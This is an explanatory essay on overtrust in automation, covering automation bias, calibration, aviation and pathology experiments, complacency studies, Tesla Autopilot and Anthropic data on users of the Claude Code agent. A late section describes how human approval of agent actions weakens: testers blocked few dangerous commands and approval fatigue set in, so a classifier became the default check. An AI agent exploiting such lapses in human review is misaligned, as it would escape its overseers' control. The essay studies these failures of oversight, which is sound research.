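# Autonomation, belief in machine objectivity, and the institutional rules that sustain overtrust in automated outputs

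## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in automation means trusting a machine's outputs more than its accuracy justifies. An automated output is any recommendation, score, alarm, record or text that a machine produces and a person or institution then acts on. Examples include a cockpit warning, a credit score, a benefits calculation, the balance in an accounting system and a paragraph from a chatbot. Research on overtrust began in aviation and later spread to medicine, computer science and military studies.

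Factors both in users and outside them can lead people to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. People may trust a machine because it has worked well for them so far, because it has a good reputation, or because they believe in machine objectivity, the idea that machines have no interests and make no mistakes. Some machines detect their own faults and stop, which gives the people who work beside them some reason to stop watching. Toyota named this design principle *jidoka*, and English-speaking engineers call it autonomation. Employers write procedures that make it easier to follow the output than to question it. Some legal systems presume that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not.

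### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its task correctly. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or rejects the output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because people also rely on systems to save time, lighten their workload or find out what the system can do. For example, a clerk who doubts a risk score may follow it anyway because there are forty more files to get through.

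Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's actual accuracy. If a weather app is right nine days in ten, a person who expects that accuracy has calibrated trust. Someone who expects it to be right every day overtrusts it, and someone who expects it to be right only half the time undertrusts it. People who undertrust a system and reject its accurate recommendations lose the benefit of them. Researchers call this rejection algorithm aversion.

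For trust to be well calibrated, it has to match a system's accuracy on each kind of task as well as on average. A user may correctly estimate that a chatbot gets nine questions in ten right but trust it as much on tax law as on spelling, even if it makes more mistakes on tax law. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to predict how a language model would do in one field from its success in another.

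### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A passenger shows automation bias if she sees her train standing at platform 4 but walks to platform 6 because she reads on her phone that it leaves from there. Complacency is monitoring a machine too little because one assumes that it is working. A driver who looks down at his phone after his car has kept its lane for an hour is complacent, even if the car never leaves the lane.

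Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows an output that is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav past a sign and into a closed road. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. A person who makes a commission error may never have looked at the other evidence, may have looked and dismissed it, or may have looked without taking it in.

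Complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it.

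Automation bias may not always be a matter of trust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an overtrust account from a cognitive heuristic account, in which the user takes a mental shortcut. A person may follow a machine out of habit or to save effort without trusting it much.

### Why overall accuracy hides over-reliance

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a user decides whether to follow each one.

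| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right outputs | 880 | 20 |
| 100 wrong outputs | 60 | 40 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user follows, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%. If rejecting a wrong output always produces a right decision, and rejecting a right output always produces a wrong one, the person and machine together make 880 + 40 = 920 correct decisions, or 92%, two percentage points better than the machine alone. A manager who looked only at this figure would conclude that human review was working, even though the reviewer let through most of the errors it was meant to catch.

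A different user could reach the same 92% by following 840 of the right outputs and 20 of the wrong ones. This user's over-reliance is 20% and under-reliance 6.7%. If following a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first user's mistakes do 620 units of harm and the second user's do 260. Overall accuracy also becomes less informative as machines improve. With a system that is right 99% of the time, a user who approves everything without reading it scores 99% but follows every wrong output, so their over-reliance is 100%.

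High over-reliance does not prove overtrust. Someone who cannot read a medical scan has no basis for rejecting one result of a 90% accurate system rather than another, and does best to follow them all. That person accepts every wrong result, so their over-reliance is 100%, but their trust may be perfectly calibrated. To show that people rely too much, a study has to give them usable evidence against the wrong outputs and measure whether they use it.

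### When a check pays

Checking every output is not always sensible either. On average, a check is worth making when

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of a check.

The detection rate is the share of checked wrong outputs that the checker recognises as wrong. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases, a checker recognises 80% of the errors, each missed error costs £500, and each check costs £2 in staff time. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.80 × £500 = £4 per output, which exceeds the cost of the check. If the detection rate falls to 40%, or the error rate to 0.5%, the saving only equals the cost.

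The rule leaves out the cost of correct outputs that a checker wrongly rejects. If the checker rejects 2.2% of correct outputs and each mistake costs £100, the average loss is about £2.18 per output. This reduces the benefit of the check to £1.82, which is less than the £2 it costs.

Overtrust suppresses checking because people act on the error rate they believe in. A user who thinks the system errs once in a thousand cases expects a check to save 40p, less than the £2 of time it takes, and reasonably skips it. In the earlier models of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, the decision similarly depends on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, as when a caseworker spends the £2 of time on a check but a claimant bears the £500 loss from a missed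 error.

### The founding experiment

In November 1999, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center published the experiment that later work on automation bias builds on. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA Ames, details the design and results. Its sample and main proportions match those in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the journal article.

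Eighty undergraduates, tested one at a time, each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events, which occurred when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the others had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the other instruments were always accurate.

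The aid gave no prompt at six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups faced the same events, so the aid caused the difference. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

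The aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They got about eleven more events right where the aid was correct, and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who followed it blindly would have scored 88. The aided students, who could also see faultless instruments, beat that score by less than one event.

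The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but these students, when asked, put both figures at about 82%. Their stated trust was therefore too low, even though they over-relied on the aid in practice. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Skitka is inconsistent about whether scepticism helped. The table of correlations shows that students who estimated more faulty instructions made fewer errors, but Skitka concludes the opposite in the text.

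The figures need to be quoted with care. The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided group 65% accuracy at the six silent events, but the reported mean is equivalent to 59%; the 65% was probably taken by mistake from the results for commission errors. Results from professional pilots are also quoted alongside those of the eighty students, though they come from separate studies. Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, by different researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

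### Pathologists and a working AI system

Students on a simulator have little at stake and no professional skill to rely on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over fifteen years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, a figure that laboratories need before some genetic tests. Each judged twenty images unaided and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions, including the wrong ones, came from a real AI system, which did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

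The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. The mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side in line with a wrong prediction. In 29 others, a correct prediction corrected an expert who had been wrong, so switches towards the AI did slightly more harm than good at this threshold.

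The 38 cases are about 7% of all aided estimates, near the 6% to 11% that the study cites from earlier medical research. This total includes estimates where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. The students' 65% is a share of wrong outputs only, so comparing the two figures does not show that experts are nine times as resistant. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary variation in an expert's estimates from one occasion to the next.

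Because the answers were percentages, the study could also measure how far people moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related measure that runs from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues found a mean of 0.51, with 0.48 in the condition without a countdown and 0.54 in the condition with one. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test that difference for significance because there were so few cases. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a checker's confidence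 is a poor sign that the check was careful.

### What changes with text, and in the workplace

All these measures require a separable piece of advice and a known right answer. Conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have neither. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one claim in a reply and reject another, that influence builds over many turns, and that career or relationship advice may have no agreed standard of correctness. They propose tracking how much of the model's text users keep in their final version, whether they open the sources, and whether they reach their goal. These additions are useful, but the amount of text a user keeps shows over-reliance only if researchers also know which parts were wrong.

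An office that processes 1,000 automated outputs has the same difficulty, because it does not know which 100 are wrong and so cannot fill in the bottom row of the table. It can get an estimate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and counting how many the checkers catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "reliance drills" of this general kind, along with greater personal accountability for decisions and task designs that keep people mentally engaged. It reports that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but that the usefulness of the countermeasures depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. A detection rate measured in one office is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

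### Three levels at which causes act

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels. The user level covers knowledge of the technology, experience with it, and confidence in oneself and in the system. The technical design level covers the interface and the feedback it gives. The organisational level covers training, procedures and policies on use. The brief leaves aside time pressure, workload and stress, which can also strengthen or weaken the bias.

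The case studies are Tesla drivers for the user level, the cockpit philosophies of Airbus and Boeing for design, and the US Army's Patriot missile system alongside the Navy's AEGIS for the organisation. Separating the levels helps to establish who could change what, since a driver cannot redesign the dashboard and a manufacturer cannot rewrite an army's doctrine. In practice, the levels overlap. One Tesla driver died in 2016 after watching a film at the wheel and ignoring repeated alerts, which looks like a failure of the user. Yet the American road safety regulator, after examining nearly a thousand crashes, also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without any training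 or certification for drivers.

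## How a run of good results builds trust

A user's own experience with a machine is one of the most reasonable grounds for trusting it. For example, a clerk might start using a program that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts. At first she checks every entry against the invoice. She finds no errors, so she considers the program more reliable, and checking seems less worth her time. She starts checking one entry in five, then only the large ones, and uses the time she saves to chase late deliveries. A few months later that work fills her day, and she would have to give some of it up to go back to checking.

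Psychologists call a more habitual form of this process learned carelessness. Someone skips a precaution, nothing bad happens, and they are rewarded with saved effort, so they skip it again. If the program gets one entry in a hundred wrong, skipping a check does no harm 99 times out of 100. The clerk can become careless without forming any view of the program's error rate. This may be why people can rely on a program more than they say they trust it, as Skitka's students did.

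### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the clerk has seen 200 correct entries in a row and that every error comes to light. (In practice some never do, which makes a record look cleaner than it is.) If the program errs at a constant rate *p*, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance of no errors in *n* entries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level, set this chance at 5%:

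(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 200 entries the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%.

A Bayesian calculation starts with an assumption about the error rate, called a prior, and revises it with each result. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* outputs, all correct, the expected error rate is 1/(*n* + 2). For 200 entries that is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

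| Correct outputs in a row | Highest error rate compatible with the record (95% level) | Bayesian estimate, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The Bayesian figure is a best single guess at the error rate, while the rule of three gives a plausible upper limit. On the earlier figures (£2 per check, 80% detection, £500 per missed error), a check pays only if the error rate is above 0.5%, so a clerk who goes by the Bayesian estimate would stop after about 200 clean entries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the next 1,000 entries would contain about 15 errors, and checking them all would cost £2,000 and prevent about £6,000 of losses.

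She would have been unlucky, since only about one user in twenty of such a program gets through 200 entries without meeting an error. But if a thousand clerks use it, about fifty of them will see no errors, and those fifty will have the most reason from their own experience to trust it. For a single decision with modest stakes, the average estimate is still the right figure to use. The upper limit deserves more weight when one error could ruin somebody, and in those cases a few hundred good results are very little evidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand at the 95% level takes about 3,000 correct outputs in a row.

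### Easy cases and hard ones

Both calculations assume that the next 200 cases will resemble the last 200. Suppose that 190 of the clerk's invoices were printed and ten were handwritten. Her record for handwritten invoices is then only ten cases long. Ten correct readings are compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate as high as about 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* overstates the limit when *n* is small.) If she has never given the program a handwritten invoice, her record contains no direct evidence about them.

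Now suppose that the program misreads one printed invoice in a thousand and one handwritten invoice in ten. The chance that the clerk sees no errors in her first 200 entries is about 29%, so a clean start would not be unusual. If her firm then takes on a group of small suppliers and half of the invoices arrive handwritten, the overall error rate rises to about 5%, ten times her estimate, even though her arithmetic was correct. A driver whose Tesla has kept its lane on the motorway for months faces the same problem at the first badly marked roadworks.

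Trust can cause this change in the mix of cases. People often try a new system on simple work first and give it harder work once it has done well, so the record that persuades them comes from the easier cases. A software update also makes earlier results weaker evidence, because they came from a different version.

### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on whether people watch a machine less when its performance is steady. The 40 participants used a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between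 high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with an alternating one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what was apparently the first of the two experiments. Twenty-four adults each faced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. When the routine worked, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key. The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its high level and nine at its low level. The experimenters asked participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also told them that the routine was not completely reliable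 and that they had to supervise it.

The difference between the constant and varying conditions was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was in all eleven blocks that followed. After the fourth block, people with a varying routine caught more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate of people with a constant routine stayed low. The constant group was no slower to respond when they did notice a failure, and both groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand. Tracking and fuel management did not differ between the groups, so the people with the varying routine had not neglected their other work to watch the gauges.

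One result fits badly with the idea that good results cause complacency. Among people with a constant routine, those whose routine caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose routine caught only nine. A machine that misses seven faults every ten minutes does not give its user a run of good results. The researchers had based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device on first encountering it and confirms that view each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, people stop watching because they think they already know what the machine does, even if its performance is mediocre. The comparison is weak, though, because it comes from a study with 24 people spread over four conditions. The people with the poor routine may also have underestimated how poor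 it was, because a malfunction that nobody caught reset itself after ten seconds.

In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was monitoring the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Steady reliability did harm only when people had other tasks, which suggests that the harm occurs when the clerk shifts her attention to her other work. The advantage of a varying routine is also an argument for training people with deliberate failures.

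The routines in these experiments failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than any airline would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

### After the first failure

Trust usually drops sharply when a user notices a machine's first failure, and then recovers slowly. Some of this is good reasoning. If the clerk's 201st entry is wrong, her Bayesian estimate of the error rate roughly doubles, from 1/202 to 2/203, or about 1%. The expected saving from a £2 check rises from just under £2 to nearly £4, so she should start checking again. She then needs another 201 correct entries to bring the estimate back down to 1/202, so a user who regains confidence slowly may be well calibrated.

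The clerk would be wrong to abandon the program altogether, since a 1% error rate may still be lower than her own. A user who took the run of correct results as proof that the program never errs has more trust to lose than one who expected occasional mistakes, and may quickly go from overtrust to undertrust. The kind of case that went wrong also matters. If the 201st invoice was handwritten, the clerk has learned a lot about the program's accuracy on handwritten invoices but very little about its accuracy on printed ones, so she has little reason to trust it less with those.

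After an automated system fails, people may monitor it more closely but still not closely enough. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues simulated a catastrophic failure by switching off the automated routine while keeping the monitoring task in place. The people who had worked with a constant routine began to catch more malfunctions, but they never reached the level of those whose routine had varied.

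### Following a robot that has already failed

People can keep following a machine that they have just seen do badly, which suggests that trust does not come only from experience. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a mobile robot at Georgia Tech. The robot first guided each participant through a building in an ordinary task, and for half of them it navigated poorly. Minutes later the experimenters set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and each participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it navigate poorly.

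Something other than a good record must have led the people in the poor-navigation group to follow the robot. They may have assumed that a robot in an emergency had been built for emergencies, or the alarm may have left them no time to think about what they had seen. However, the experiment cannot show that the bad experience had no effect, because everyone in both groups followed and the groups could not have differed in the expected direction. By the formula the clerk used for her invoices, 13 followers out of 13 are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 21%.

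The emergency was staged, so participants may also have relied on the robot without trusting it. Anyone who thought the fire was fake risked nothing by following a bad guide. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers thought that participants might have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or believed they had to follow to complete the experiment. The researchers also noted that university students may trust technology more than other people do.

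Robinette and colleagues were able to stop people following the robot by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some participants went where it directed them, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Experience therefore did affect whether people followed the robot, at least when the failure was recent and happened during the same task. The earlier failure may have had less effect because people treated a tour of the building and an evacuation as separate tasks, although both depend on whether the robot can find its way.

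### Experienced users of AI agents

Users of AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software tools, for example by editing files or running commands, build up records far longer than any experiment allows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can turn on automatic approval.

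People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

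The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. Manual approval is the default, so some users may just have been slow to change the setting. People who disliked the agent's work probably quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a larger share of satisfied users in the experienced group. The higher interruption rate is also ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. When it sorted interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user who interrupts out of impatience is not necessarily checking the work.

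Some of the added freedom seems to match better performance. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent really improved that much, people were right to intervene less. Figures from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, are less reassuring. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Errors are usually more likely and more harmful in complex work, so by the rule for when a check is worthwhile, it should receive more attention. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

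Knowledge of the task may distinguish sensible delegation from overtrust better than experience with the tool does. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user knew the subject. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. The users who delegated the most work per instruction were therefore among those who got the best results.

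This is evidence against the view that delegating more means trusting too much, but the measures are partly circular. The model rated people as more expert if they gave precise directions and asked for the right checks, so good supervision was part of the definition of expertise. Signs of success included passing tests, saved code and the user's statement that the work was done, so a session could count as a success even if the user overlooked a bug and thanked the agent.

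Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and suggests that approval can become a habit. That figure alone is weak evidence of how well users supervise, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Judging their supervision requires knowing how many wrong actions they catch. The software blog Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them. The testers' rate was roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

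The decline within a session looks like the clerk's, but boredom could produce it as easily as trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the weakness of human review, because it was defending its decision to replace that review with the classifier as the default. If the figures are right, though, experienced users who stop approving each command give up a check that was catching very little. Whether watching the agent run is a better check depends on how many dangerous actions they notice, which the rate at which they interrupt it does not measure.

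## Reputation and what people expect before first use

People usually trust a machine to some degree before they have used it. The clerk's firm may have bought the invoice program because other firms recommended it, or because its maker advertised 99.9% accuracy. A clerk who believes that figure has little reason to check every entry, even on her first day, before she has seen how the program performs.

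### Three layers of trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general willingness to depend on machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust depends on what the person knows about the particular system. Pak et al. (2017) explain in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that traits such as age and culture affect dispositional trust, while the task and the type of system affect situational trust. A nurse may be inclined to trust machines in general, trust an infusion pump less on a chaotic night shift, and trust a particular model because her hospital has used it for years.

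Trust based on reputation is a form of learned trust, because a nurse who has only heard about a pump from other people has still learned something about it. Hoff and Bashir call the trust that exists before use initial learned trust, and the trust that changes during use dynamic learned trust. An undeserved reputation does the most harm when dynamic learned trust is slow to correct initial learned trust.

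The effect of reputation is hard to isolate in surveys. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate the chatbot. Students who rated its reputation higher also trusted it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.23), but the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for six other qualities, including expertise. Reputation may still have mattered, because if a student thinks ChatGPT is an expert because everyone says so, part of reputation's effect is counted as an effect of expertise. Experiments avoid this problem by giving people the same machine and changing only the description.

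### Expert and novice labels

In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), Madhavan had people screen airline luggage with the help of an adviser. The adviser was either a human or a machine, and was described as either an expert or a novice. In the version that Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2007, the advice was right either 90% or 70% of the time.

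Participants relied more on a novice machine than on a novice human. But when an expert machine made errors, they relied on it less than on a human expert. One explanation is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine either works almost perfectly or is useless. An impressive label can therefore lead to undertrust once the machine makes a mistake. Participants still reported more trust in machines than in humans, even where they relied on the machines less.

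People do not prefer machines for every task. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, asked participants to choose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs while a human and a machine both advised them. Participants trusted the human more unless the machine's credentials were far better. People may think a machine is suited to finding a weapon in a suitcase but that judging what insurgents will do requires a person.

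### False statements about reliability

Researchers can test the effect of a maker's accuracy claims more directly by giving people a false figure. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave every participant an aid that was right 75% of the time, but told one group it was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in another.

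At the start, people in each group expected the aid to be as reliable as they had heard. Those who had heard it was 90% reliable stopped overestimating it after the first day, but those who had heard 60% still underestimated it when the experiment ended. The groups differed little in how they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or rose with experience.

The effect of the inflated claim probably wore off quickly because the aid failed so often. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes an average of five errors in 20 outputs. If it were 90% reliable, a user would see five or more errors only about 4% of the time, so people soon had good evidence against the claim. A false claim about a very reliable machine takes much longer to expose. If the maker claims one error in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 100, the user has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 outputs.

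The weight that a user gives the claim matters too. Suppose the clerk reads that her program misreads one invoice in 1,000, but on her firm's mixture of printed and handwritten invoices the true error rate is 5%. She finds five errors in her first 100 invoices. If she treats the claim as worth 1,000 invoices of her own experience, her new estimate is

(1 + 5) ÷ (1,000 + 100) ≈ 0.55%,

which is still nine times too low. If she treats it as worth only 20 invoices, her estimate is (0.02 + 5) ÷ (20 + 100), or about 4.2%.

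In a simulated military command task, Marusich (2016) found that people did poorly when they had incorrect information about a source's reliability. Accurate information seems to help. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that drivers' trust in a highly automated car fell after malfunctions and requests to take over, then recovered as the car drove without errors. Transparent information before the first drive prevented this temporary fall. A driver who already knows that the car cannot cope with faded lane markings learns little from that failure.

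### AI placebos

Some researchers have tested the effect of the label "AI" by attaching it to a system that does nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble 20 words online, with 45 seconds for each. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and another that the AI would adjust it by reading their stress and emotions through a webcam. A third group expected no help. All three groups received the same words in random order, with no adjustment of difficulty.

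Among the 255 people analysed, those who believed in the error-based AI had higher expectations of their performance than the control group (r = 0.24, a fairly small effect) and still rated their performance higher afterwards (r = 0.17). The webcam story made no significant difference before or after the task. On a seven-point scale, average ratings fell from 4.12 before the puzzles to 2.93 after, by about the same amount in every group. Doing the task therefore lowered people's opinion of their performance without removing the label's effect. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the sham webcam AI, and rated their performance higher with it. Neither experiment showed a significant effect on errors.

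Warnings may not undo such expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance in a letter-recognition task. Participants expected to do well with either description. On average, they did perform somewhat better with the sham AI, and the researchers used a model of the decisions to attribute this to faster gathering of information. A replication confirmed that negative descriptions did not change expectations. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting effect of the 60% figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments. People may find it easier to believe that an aid is mediocre than that it will make them worse.

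A more recent study found the effect on expectations but none on performance. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students the same computer mouse three times: once as an ordinary mouse, once with supposed AI that predicted their movements, and once with supposed AI that used a sensor on their other hand. The researchers even staged a minor setup error to make the story convincing. The task used Fitts' law, which predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target:

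movement time = *a* + *b* × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1),

where *a* and *b* depend on the person and the device. Each student made 675 clicks. They expected to do better with either version of the AI, but their speed, accuracy, perceived workload and ratings of usability did not differ significantly. With 28 people, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. The students also knew about all three versions when they answered the question about expectations, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

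None of these systems gave advice, so the experiments cannot show whether the label makes people follow wrong outputs. An earlier study that von Felten and colleagues cite comes closer to testing this. It found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how far they took its advice. On this evidence, labels affect beliefs more consistently than behavior.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

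Drivers get much less feedback than participants in these experiments, because a driver-assistance system can work for months without a serious error. Tesla has sold such systems under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", though both require an alert driver at all times. Tesla classes Autosteer, the steering feature of Autopilot, as Level 2 on an engineering scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no driver needed).

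In 2016, in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's then president Jon McNeill tried the system in a Model X. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been absorbed in emails and calls, which he acknowledged was not a recommended use. The product's name can hardly have misled the company's president, so his email is better evidence that a run of good results can make people less attentive, even when they know the official limits.

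The crash that killed the driver watching a film happened when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, later opened over 40 investigations into crashes with reported use of Autopilot features. In its initial investigations, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". Calling the misuse "foreseeable" puts some of the responsibility on Tesla, since a manufacturer can design against misuse it can predict.

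In its December 2023 recall, Tesla conceded that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall's software update could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

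California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed the names Tesla used. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". CBT News' *Tesla fails to dismiss California DMV claims of misleading self-driving marketing* reports that Tesla's lawyers replied that Tesla had told drivers in its disclosures to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what future software might do.

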